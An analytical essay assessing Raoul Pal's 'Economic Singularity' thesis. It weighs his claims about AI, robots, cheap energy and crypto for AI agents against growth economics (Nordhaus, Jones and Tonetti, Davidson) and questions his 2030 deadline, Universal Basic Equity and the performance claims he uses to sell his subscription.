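But refinancing does not in itself require new money. When a bond matures, its owner is repaid and can buy the replacement. The central bank has to buy bonds only if it wants to hold interest rates below what investors would otherwise demand. From mid-2022 the Fed was shrinking its balance sheet while the US Treasury kept refinancing its debts, so the link between refinancing and new money is a policy choice.

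One subscriber made a similar point under the report. He noted that Chinese technology shares had moved almost in step with American ones until the Chinese government intervened in 2021, and asked whether a change of policy could break Pal's pattern elsewhere. Another doubted that central banks could still finance debt without raising consumer prices. Pal replied that the next instalment would "hopefully" answer him.

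AI could interrupt this chain at its first step by restoring growth. If GDP grew by 10% a year and debt by 5%, debt would halve relative to GDP in about fifteen years, and central banks would have far less reason to create money. That would be good for the economy but a problem for Pal's investment case, which relies on both an AI boom and continuing debasement.

The gains would also have to take a form that governments can tax. *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026), from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, points out that free or very cheap digital services can make people better off without adding much to GDP, and so do little to ease the burden of public debt.

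### What Pal meant by the Economic Singularity

By May 2024, Pal was predicting that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people, would rapidly become more powerful and cheaper over the next six years. He made the prediction on a page promoting the Exponentialist, the research subscription he runs with the technology writer David Mattin. He expected "infinite knowledge workers" to enter the economy and asked what GDP would even mean in such a world. Mattin called AI the most consequential trend within the Exponential Age. Pal concluded that people had until 2030 to make as much money as possible.

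In his LinkedIn article *The Economic Singularity*, Pal defined the economic singularity as "a point beyond which traditional economic frameworks will no longer be applicable". He expected AI, robots and cheap energy to bring it about by 2030.

Pal puts AI first, writing that it already performed like a person with an IQ of 100 in many fields and would soon surpass human intelligence "by orders of magnitude". A firm that needs another lawyer or analyst has to find, train and pay one, but it can make as many copies of a capable AI system as its computers can run. The supply of intellectual work would then depend on chips and electricity instead of births and schooling.

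Pal argued that robots would do the same for physical work. As evidence, he said that companies like Amazon already had more robots than human workers, but Amazon had about 750,000 robots at the time and roughly twice as many employees. He also expected humanoid robots to do jobs that machines could not yet do, though he did not estimate how many of them factories could build by 2030.

His third force was nearly free electricity from solar, geothermal and nuclear power. He thought it and AI would together let economies grow "at rates previously unimaginable".

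Pal also expected AI to design, test and launch products almost instantly, so competitors could copy a successful business as soon as it appeared. This would undermine the usual way of valuing shares, which is to add up expected future profits after discounting the later ones. A company that earns $1 a share every year is worth $10 a share to an investor who wants a 10% return. If competitors wipe out its profits after three years, it is worth $2.49 a share. Pal thought stock market listings would then be too slow, and that companies would raise money more as crypto projects did in 2017, when they sold new tokens directly to the public.

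This argument is coherent, but it also applies to technology companies, which Pal recommended as investments. Rapid copying could even slow progress. In an interview with the research group Epoch AI, the Stanford economist Phil Trammell described growth models in which innovators invest only if they expect a temporary monopoly. He saw a hint of the problem in the market for language models, where each company spends heavily on a lead it soon loses.

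Finally, Pal expected human contact to become more valuable. He said travel, healthcare and personal services would hold their value, and advised businesses to build communities. This is plausible, but if people still want other people to provide much of what they buy, those services can't expand as fast as software, and they will slow the growth of the whole economy.

### Chace and Nordhaus used the term first

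In a post announcing his 2016 book *The Economic Singularity*, the British AI writer Calum Chace (2016) predicted that most humans would become unemployable within a few decades, because machines would do anything people do for money "cheaper, faster and better". Robin Hanson, an economist whom the book discusses, objected in Overcoming Bias' *On Economic Singularity* that Chace relied mainly on impressive recent demonstrations. Hanson said people had cited similar demonstrations in every earlier automation boom as proof that this time was different.

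William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who later won the Nobel prize, had already used the phrase in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015) to mean a boundary after which AI and computing make economic growth accelerate sharply. His 2017 revision put the threshold at growth of 20% a year. An observer could check Chace's version, which is about jobs, or Nordhaus's, which is about growth. Pal's is harder to test because he doesn't say which frameworks have to fail or how anyone would know that they had.

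For Nordhaus, whether growth keeps accelerating depends on how easily information technology can replace other inputs, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is above one, businesses respond to cheaper computing by using so much more of it that its share of their costs rises. Computing gradually becomes the main input to production, and since computers also help to make more computers, growth keeps accelerating. If the elasticity is below one, computing's share of costs shrinks as it gets cheaper, and the economy eventually grows only as fast as the inputs that remain scarce.

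Nordhaus simulated the first case with an elasticity of 1.25 and capital that became 10% more productive each year. Growth exploded after about 70 years. Wages exploded too, although workers' share of income fell towards zero. This outcome is very different from the mass unemployability that Chace expected. Nordhaus then looked for six signs of an approaching Singularity in US data.

| Sign | Result |
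|---|---|
| Capital replaces labour easily (elasticity above one) | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth accelerates | No |
| Capital's share of income rises | Yes, reaching 80% around 2100 |
| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | No |
| Information technology's share of capital rises | Yes, but more than a century from dominance |
| Unmeasured gains from computing appear in other industries | No |

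The 80% mark matters because growth in his simulation passed 20% a year at about that point. He called the projection "primitive". A straight-line projection is likely to give too late a date for a process that speeds up.

Nordhaus's data end around 2015, but newer figures don't change the picture much. Jones and Tonetti, two Stanford economists, put capital's share at 42% in 2023. At the pace Nordhaus used, about half a percentage point a year, it would reach 80% shortly after 2100. US productivity has grown by 2.2% a year in the current business cycle, up from about 1.5% in the previous one, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. This is a real improvement, and AI may explain part of it, but growth is still far from explosive.

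### How slow tasks hold back growth

US income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, a period that included the arrival of electrification, antibiotics and the internet. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes Charles Jones's observation that a desktop computer is now roughly 100 million times as powerful as the best machines of the early 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times more productive. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones attributes this to weak links. A computer can do a calculation almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which calculation is worth doing.

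Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, turned this into a formula. Suppose AI performs some set of tasks with unlimited productivity, and those tasks now account for a share *s* of GDP. With an elasticity of substitution between tasks of σ, below one, output is multiplied by

(1/(1 − *s*))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

Software is about 2% of US GDP. With σ at 0.5, unlimited free software would raise output by about 2%. For all intellectual work that can be done remotely on a computer, they take *s* to be one third. With their preferred σ of 0.3, output is multiplied by 1.5^(0.3/0.7), a gain of just under 20%. On this calculation, Pal's infinite knowledge workers would produce a large one-off rise in income, but everything that still needs manual work, buildings or face-to-face contact would limit further gains.

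The calculation assumes that people replaced by AI do not move to the remaining tasks, so it leaves out an important gain. If they could do those tasks as productively as the people and machines already there, the exponent would become 1/(1 − σ) and output would rise by about 78%. The actual gain is probably between the two estimates, since an accountant can't quickly become an electrician. Cheap energy has a smaller effect under either assumption. If energy makes up 6% of costs, making it free would raise output by about 3% without such movement and 9% with it.

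These are one-time jumps. For growth to keep accelerating, automation has to keep spreading, which Jones and Tonetti also modelled. In their model, AI helps produce new ideas as well as goods, and the ideas lead to more automation. If automation continues at the pace of American business since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income in the model then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

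That exception determines long-run growth. If 3% of tasks permanently require human labour, growth eventually falls back to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5% a year. Their examples of work likely to stay human for decades include running a kindergarten class and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. These examples overlap with the personal services Pal expects to gain value.

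The estimates are less reliable than the logic. They depend on data about which tasks businesses automated each year, which Jones and Tonetti got by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, a measurement they call "heroic." In their main estimate, machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers. If automation was half as fast as ChatGPT reported, that minimum drops to 0.1 points.

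*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) proposes human checking as the last weak link. Even if AI does 99% of the work, people may still have to check the results, and their time is limited. But AI can also learn to check work, so this limit holds only where people can't trust AI to do the checking or the law doesn't allow it.

### The case for explosive growth

The best argument for Pal's idea of machines as population comes from economic history. In a 2021 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson pointed out that 2% growth is a recent pattern. World growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% a year, but only a few hundred to rise from 0.3% to 3%. New ideas raised output, higher output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. Around 1880, families in richer countries began to have fewer children as incomes rose, which broke this feedback loop.

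AI could restore the feedback loop between output and ideas. Higher output would fund more AI systems instead of more people, and those systems would produce further ideas. Davidson judged growth above 30% a year by 2100 plausible but far from certain.

This loop has to overcome the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. In the United States over the past century, research effort has had to grow about three times as fast as productivity, according to work that Trammell cites. At that ratio, growth would accelerate only if each 1% improvement in technology led to more than 3% more research. Better software alone might not be enough, because software that is 1% more efficient lets the same computers run only about 1% more AI researchers. But the requirement may be easier to meet in software, where progress has been much faster than in the economy as a whole.

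*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines several such loops. Progress in one research field helps the others, and higher output pays for more research in all of them. In a simple simulation with full automation of software research and only 5% automation elsewhere, growth exploded within six years. Bottlenecks did not prevent this as long as automation spread quickly enough. If software research were fully automated in 2027, growth would explode in the early 2030s, not far from Pal's date.

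Research may not speed up as smoothly as it does in the model. Trammell gives the example of an assembly line, which engineers can improve only so much in five minutes, however many of them the factory hires. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* applies this limit to AI research. Trammell adds that this limit could loosen, because much of the difficulty lies in splitting a project among people who each understand only part of it, and a larger AI system could understand more of it on its own.

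Trammell and Korinek reviewed the theory and found that fully automating production would by itself raise growth dramatically, because machines could then build more machines. Automating research alone might not be enough. Robots are therefore at least as important as AGI to Pal's forecast, although he says much less about how quickly they could spread.

Much of the disagreement is about timing. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes most of the disagreement to the importance economists give to weak links. In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth*, Bayesian Investor (2026) finds much of Jones's reasoning sensible but expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, on the view that automation will arrive earlier than Jones allows. AI's rapid progress in mathematics and programming supports that view for intellectual work, but it is weaker evidence about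 how soon robots will do physical work such as rewiring old houses.

Growth figures may give little early indication of how much AI will eventually raise output. Trammell describes a researcher at OpenAI who had to explain an idea to him by email and then on a video call. A language model could have written the email, but she would then have had to learn its wording before the call, so writing it herself was quicker. If many jobs work like this, AI could have little effect on output until it can do nearly the whole job, and then a large effect quite suddenly.

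A single quarter of fast productivity growth would not settle the matter. US productivity grew at an annual rate of 5.2% in the third quarter of 2025 and, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026), 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026. Over the year between those quarters it rose by only 2.1%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The FAI analysis suggests a stricter test based on GDP. GDP growth at an annual rate of 5% would still fall within the normal range, but one quarter at 10%, if not explained by recovery from a crisis, would be strong evidence that the old trend had broken.

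## From 2025 to the book of November 2026: AI agents, crypto and a 2030 deadline

By 2025, Pal was less concerned with whether AI would revive growth than with who would own the results. He described AI and robots as "infinite humans" entering the economy and asked "who gets paid for that growth?", according to summaries.pages.dev's *The AI & Crypto Expert*, a machine-made summary of an interview. His answer was crypto, because he expected AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, to do much of their business over blockchains. Ordinary people could buy those blockchains' tokens beforehand.

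In May 2026, Pal told CoinDesk that AI was an "apex intelligence", according to TodayOnChain's *Raoul Pal says AI and crypto are reshaping the global economy*. At the Consensus conference in Miami that year, he said AI's capabilities were doubling annually, Coinlive reports. It isn't clear what he thinks is doubling. In a recording released in August 2025, he expected AI's IQ to rise from 100 to 400 and then 1,000, according to a machine-generated summary in Big Degen Energy's *URGENT* (2025). But IQ ranks people against each other, with 15 points to a standard deviation, so a score of 400 would be 20 standard deviations above average and have no practical meaning.

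METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, uses a more concrete measure, the time a skilled person would need for the tasks a model can complete. In 2025 it found that this time had doubled about every seven months since 2019, so by that measure Pal's annual doubling was too slow.

### Why agents might pay in crypto

An agent that buys computing power or data has to pay for it, and "last thing I checked, AI can't get a bank account", Pal said in the August 2025 recording. In a post on X on 27 April 2026, he added that the dollar doesn't divide below a cent, payments take time to settle, and permissions vary by country. He concluded that "agents run on crypto rails because nothing else works", according to Onomiblock's *Crypto Will Become the World's First Permissionless Equity System, Says Raoul Pal* (2026). Stablecoins would handle payments in dollars, and the blockchains' own tokens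 would handle the rest.

An agent can pay with its owner's card or bank account, so the claim that "nothing else works" is too strong. Visa and Mastercard both announced products for this in April 2025. AI companies already charge fractions of a cent per request and bill the customer for the total later. Crypto has a clearer advantage when two agents deal with each other only once, perhaps across a border, and the seller wants final payment immediately.

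Some agents pay this way. TLDR Crypto (2026) summarises an investment note that found 92.8% of "real" agent payments by value ran on Base, a blockchain operated by the exchange Coinbase, and 99.8% were in USDC, a dollar stablecoin. These figures cover only payments made over blockchains, so they don't show how much agents spend in total or how often they use cards instead.

For comparison, Visa processed about 234 billion transactions in its 2024 financial year, and customers spent roughly $13 trillion on its cards. If agents made as many payments at one cent each, they would spend $2.3 billion. Agents could therefore make more payments than people long before they account for much of the money spent.

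According to Coinlive, Pal also expects agents to outnumber human users of decentralised finance by three to two within five years. This could easily happen, because one person can run hundreds of agents. In *Who's trading your crypto?* (Ang, 2026), Alex Svanevik, head of the blockchain analytics company Nansen, predicts that trading through agents will be the norm by 2028. But people who trade crypto already use blockchains, so handing their trades to agents wouldn't show that agents need crypto to buy anything else.

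### Universal Basic Equity

Pal rejects universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone. He argues that governments can't monitor the AI economy well enough to tax it. His alternative is "Universal Basic Equity", in which people buy tokens and share in the growth of the networks that agents use. "For the first time in history, anyone can own the infrastructure layer," he said in his CoinDesk interview, quoted in Kim's *Raoul Pal Says AI, Crypto Are Recasting Global Economy Faster Than Expected*.

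Pal is partly right, since a person with a phone but no access to an American brokerage account may find it easier to buy ether than shares in an AI company. However, most people buy crypto through exchanges that check their identity, so his promise of "no KYC walls" (KYC means "know your customer") often holds only after the first purchase.

The larger problem is that people have to buy this equity, so it is not universal as a basic income would be. Pal advises investing 10% of monthly earnings for a decade. Over the next four years, someone who earns $3,000 a month would put in $14,400, someone who earns $300 would put in $1,440, and someone who has already lost their job to AI would put in nothing. The advice also fits poorly with his deadline, because a decade of saving from April 2026 would end six years after he expects ordinary economic rules to fail.

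A token also doesn't give its owner a share of the companies that use the blockchain. If agents spent $10 trillion a year over blockchains that charge fees of 0.01%, the fees would come to $1 billion, however profitable the agents' work was. Low fees would attract agents but leave less for token owners. The investment note in TLDR Crypto is an argument for buying Coinbase shares. Coinbase keeps nearly all the yield on USDC held in its products and half of the yield on balances elsewhere. If agents mostly pay in USDC, much of the profit will go to shareholders.

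Live Bitcoin News' *Why Crypto Might Be the Last Wealth Move You Ever Need* reports that Pal's April post listed three supports besides tokens: income from human attention, culture and community; cheaper goods and services; and a tax on the electricity that data centres use. The tax undermines his objection to basic income, because governments can meter a data centre's electricity even if they can't follow its software, and they could pay out the revenue to everyone.

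The tax would have to be heavy to replace wages, though. The International Energy Agency expects data centres to use about 945 billion kilowatt-hours in 2030. A tax of ten cents per kilowatt-hour would raise about $95 billion, or $11 a year for each person in the world. A country with many data centres and few people could pay its citizens far more.

### Do the technologies speed each other up?

The link from AI to AI research has the best evidence. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the speed-up to AI's help with the research. METR had access to internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the estimate. The estimate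 also covers only one company and one kind of task.

Evidence that AI is speeding up robotics is much weaker, though the link is plausible because AI models can help robots recognise objects and follow spoken instructions. Factories installed about 526,000 industrial robots in 2021 and 542,000 in 2024, an increase of only 3%, according to the International Federation of Robotics. Those figures predate the strongest AI models and are a poor guide to humanoid robots, which could still spread quickly. Pal expected robots to spread more slowly than software, according to Big Degen Energy.

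Pal expects cheap electricity to multiply what AI can do, but AI is currently making this partly harder to achieve because data centres are adding to demand. The International Energy Agency estimated that they used 415 billion kilowatt-hours in 2024 and forecast more than double that for 2030. The extra demand may pay for new power stations and eventually lower costs, but in the meantime AI companies have to compete with other customers for electricity.

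The "Universal Code", a framework Pal published on 13 May 2026, holds that all complex systems, including markets, optimise for the intelligence they produce per unit of energy, according to CryptoNewsLive's *Raoul Pal Says AI Is No Longer a Tech Story* (2026). He inferred that the US government would weaken the dollar and push down oil prices to support data centre construction. But oil produces less than 1% of American electricity, so its price affects data centres mainly through construction costs and the wider economy. A government might also want cheap oil before an election even if no one were building data centres, as Pal's own reference to the midterms suggests.

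*Where AI meets blockchain*, an analysis from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance (Wu, 2026), describes several links between AI and crypto: Bitcoin mining sites that have become AI data centres, tokens that people use to buy and sell AI computing power, and software that makes financial transactions without a human. These links are real, but they don't all strengthen crypto. When a mining company converts a site to AI, its shareholders may gain, but the site no longer helps secure the Bitcoin network.

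Crypto has also done little to speed up AI so far. The leading AI companies raise money from investors and customers in ordinary currencies, and they could keep improving their models without blockchains. Pal's claim that the technologies accelerate each other is therefore much better supported within AI than across the four technologies he usually lists.

### The 2030 deadline

In May 2024, Pal wrote that AGI would transform the economy over "the next 6 years". By March 2026, the sales page for his research subscription, *The Exponentialist*, carried nearly the same text, with four years in place of six. In October 2026, he wrote on X that "we have maybe four years" before the world stops working as it does now (quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *Investor Says We're Rapidly Approaching the Point At Which Economic Systems Collapse*).

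Counted from the date of each statement, these deadlines fall in May, March and October 2030, so Pal has not kept pushing the date back. The recording released in August 2025 still gave people "six years", which would mean 2031, but he may have made it well before its release.

His timing for AI itself now looks reasonable, and perhaps late. In a 2025 conversation with Darius Dale of the research firm 42 Macro, he predicted artificial superintelligence within five years. *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives 2027 as every author's expected date for AI that can replace the best human AI researchers, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. It puts the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. Sentinel, another forecasting group, moved its date for superhuman AI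 from 2031 to about 2028, according to Nextgov/FCW. The AI Futures forecast relies mainly on an estimate that AI is speeding up research at one laboratory, so it partly repeats the evidence for the strongest link in Pal's thesis.

However, these groups forecast what AI will be able to do, while Pal's deadline is about the economy, where slower tasks could hold back growth for years. The forecasts make 2030 more plausible as the date of a major economic change, but they don't show that economic frameworks will stop applying.

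Pal set himself a shorter test in his May 2026 post. The dollar's value against other major currencies and the yield on ten-year US government bonds both had to stay below their recent four-month highs through 7 September. If either rose above its high and stayed there, he would have been wrong. Market commentators rarely name such conditions in advance, and Pal deserves credit for doing so. But many things move the dollar and bond yields, so passing the test would have only weakly supported a theory about intelligence and energy.

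On 2 November, EconoTimes' *Raoul Pal Says AI Demand Persisted Through a Temporary Liquidity Setback* (2026) reported that Pal blamed a stronger dollar and higher short-term interest rates for pressure on valuations. The stronger dollar fits poorly with his earlier prediction of a deliberately weaker one, but it doesn't establish what happened to his two measures before the September cut-off.

### Jobs, regulation and the risk from AI

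In his 2023 blog post, Pal mentioned that AI might take people's jobs, then set the subject aside. "I can't deal with the problems. I'm not a politician," he wrote, adding that he could deal with the opportunity. He has since said much more about jobs. He expects AI to replace entire job sectors, according to 42 Macro, and thinks machines will push the value of both knowledge and labour towards zero. His main answer to the loss of wages is Universal Basic Equity.

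Pal said in the August 2025 recording that regulators had "zero chance" of catching up with AI, because it moves so fast and can shift between countries. This is truer of software that anyone can download than of the largest AI systems, which depend on data centres that are hard to move across borders. Pal's own electricity tax relies on governments being able to find those data centres.

Pal has said very little about alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. He gives no view on it in his blog post or sales pages, and the published accounts of his 2026 posts and talks don't include one. The programme notes for Blockworks' *AI Will Drive The Biggest Boom In History* include the question of whether people are "losing control of the systems we're building", but the listed topics are superintelligence, human value, crypto for agents and longevity.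 He has not publicly said how developers should keep a superintelligent system under control, or what should happen if they can't.

This omission matters for the investment advice. Emad Mostaque, the former head of Stability AI, who endorsed Pal's new book, puts the chance of AI "doom" at 50%, according to Shapira's *Emad Mostaque Has A 50% P(Doom) & A Plan To Lower It*. If AI destroys or disempowers humanity, a good portfolio won't help anyone. Even in a milder scenario, Pal suggests on his sales page that whoever trains AGI on global markets could "theoretically" capture all the value. He doesn't explain why such a system would leave large gains for small investors in crypto.

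Pal also predicts that politics will shift from capital against labour to humanists against transhumanists, according to the notes for his conversation with 42 Macro. Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind, while humanists here would defend human life as it is. That split is plausible, especially if AI leads to brain implants or much longer lives. But Pal's own question about who gets paid for growth is about capital and labour, and that conflict will probably intensify if machines take most jobs and a few people own the machines.

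### The Everything Code

Harriman House, a business imprint of Pan Macmillan, published Pal's first book, *The Everything Code*, on 3 November 2026. Pan Macmillan's page describes a 208-page book that explains "predictable economic cycles driven by debt refinancing" and presents technology and crypto as "life rafts" from currency debasement. The synopsis says the book will help readers thrive in the Exponential Age, but it mentions AI only as a tool used in writing the book. In outline, the book is closer to Pal's theories of 2021 and 2023 than to his recent posts about agents.

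Pal said he was juggling four roles and would never have had time to write the book himself. The publisher worked with its sister company CHAPTR to build Weave, an AI application that drew on his speeches, published work and analytical frameworks. Editors then shaped the text with Pal, and AI research tools and human reviewers checked the facts. Pan Macmillan's *Macro analyst Raoul Pal and Harriman House announce "human originated, AI-facilitated" book* says the cover, the retail listings and an author's note disclose the process.

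This is a small example of what Pal predicts, since AI made it possible to produce a book he had no time to write. It also shows the weak links that slow such gains, because people still had to edit and check it. Weave drew only on Pal's archive, which is a drawback for a book of contested economics, because any answer to his critics had to come from Pal, his editors or something he had already written. Fact-checking can correct wrong numbers but may still miss a correlation that proves less than he thinks.

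The publisher's page lists four endorsements under "Reviews", from Mostaque, Peter Diamandis (founder of the XPRIZE competitions), and the investors Micky Malka and Dan Tapiero. Tapiero praises Pal's newsletter, *Global Macro Investor*, and doesn't mention the book.

Three days before the book's publication, Joe Wilkins, writing in Futurism, called Pal's October post "nakedly self-promotional". He noted that it came with a podcast clip and a link to buy the book, and argued that such strong claims needed stronger evidence. The podcast belongs to Kevin Follonier, though Wilkins's wording implies that it is Pal's. Follonier had published an earlier conversation with Pal as *The AI Race Will Make Crypto Holders Rich*. Wilkins is right about the promotion, but his complaint about vagueness is more important. Pal's statement that "even the idea of running a business" will stop meaning what it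 does today is as hard to test as his original definition of the Economic Singularity.

### What Pal sells

Pal's income depends on people taking the thesis seriously. Besides his crypto fund business, he sells the Exponentialist for $1,500 a year or $799 for six months. Crypto companies also sponsor his podcast. Raoul Pal: The Journey Man's *Why Crypto Will Power the AI Agent Economy* (2026) included an ad for loans at 8.91% interest, secured on the borrower's crypto.

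According to its sales page, The Exponentialist's portfolio has outperformed the Nasdaq "by nearly 2x since early 2023". But the service began around November 2023, since Pal celebrated its first six months in May 2024. He claimed then to have beaten the Nasdaq "by 3x" since the launch. The later figure on the sales page includes most of a year when subscribers could not have followed the portfolio, and technology shares and crypto both rose sharply in those months.

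The choice of date can make a large difference. Suppose an index gains 45% before the launch and 60% after it, for a total of 132%. A portfolio gains 120% before and the same 60% after, for a total of 252%. The portfolio has gained nearly twice as much as the index, yet someone who subscribed at the launch did no better than the index. Pal's results after the launch may have been much better than in this example, but the headline figure isn't enough to tell.

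The page also advertises a 92% "win rate" for individual holdings, up from 70% in 2024. A win rate doesn't measure the size of gains and losses. If nine of ten equal holdings rise 5% and the tenth falls 90%, the win rate is 90% but the portfolio loses 4.5%.

Pal admits on the same page that he is biased. His financial interest gives him a reason to choose flattering dates, stress urgency and say little about outcomes in which investing wouldn't help, but it doesn't make the thesis false. METR's estimate would be just as strong, and his crypto forecasts just as far off, if he sold nothing. He may also own many of the assets he recommends and lose money if he is wrong, but subscribers who paid $1,500 for his advice have spent that money whether or not he is right.
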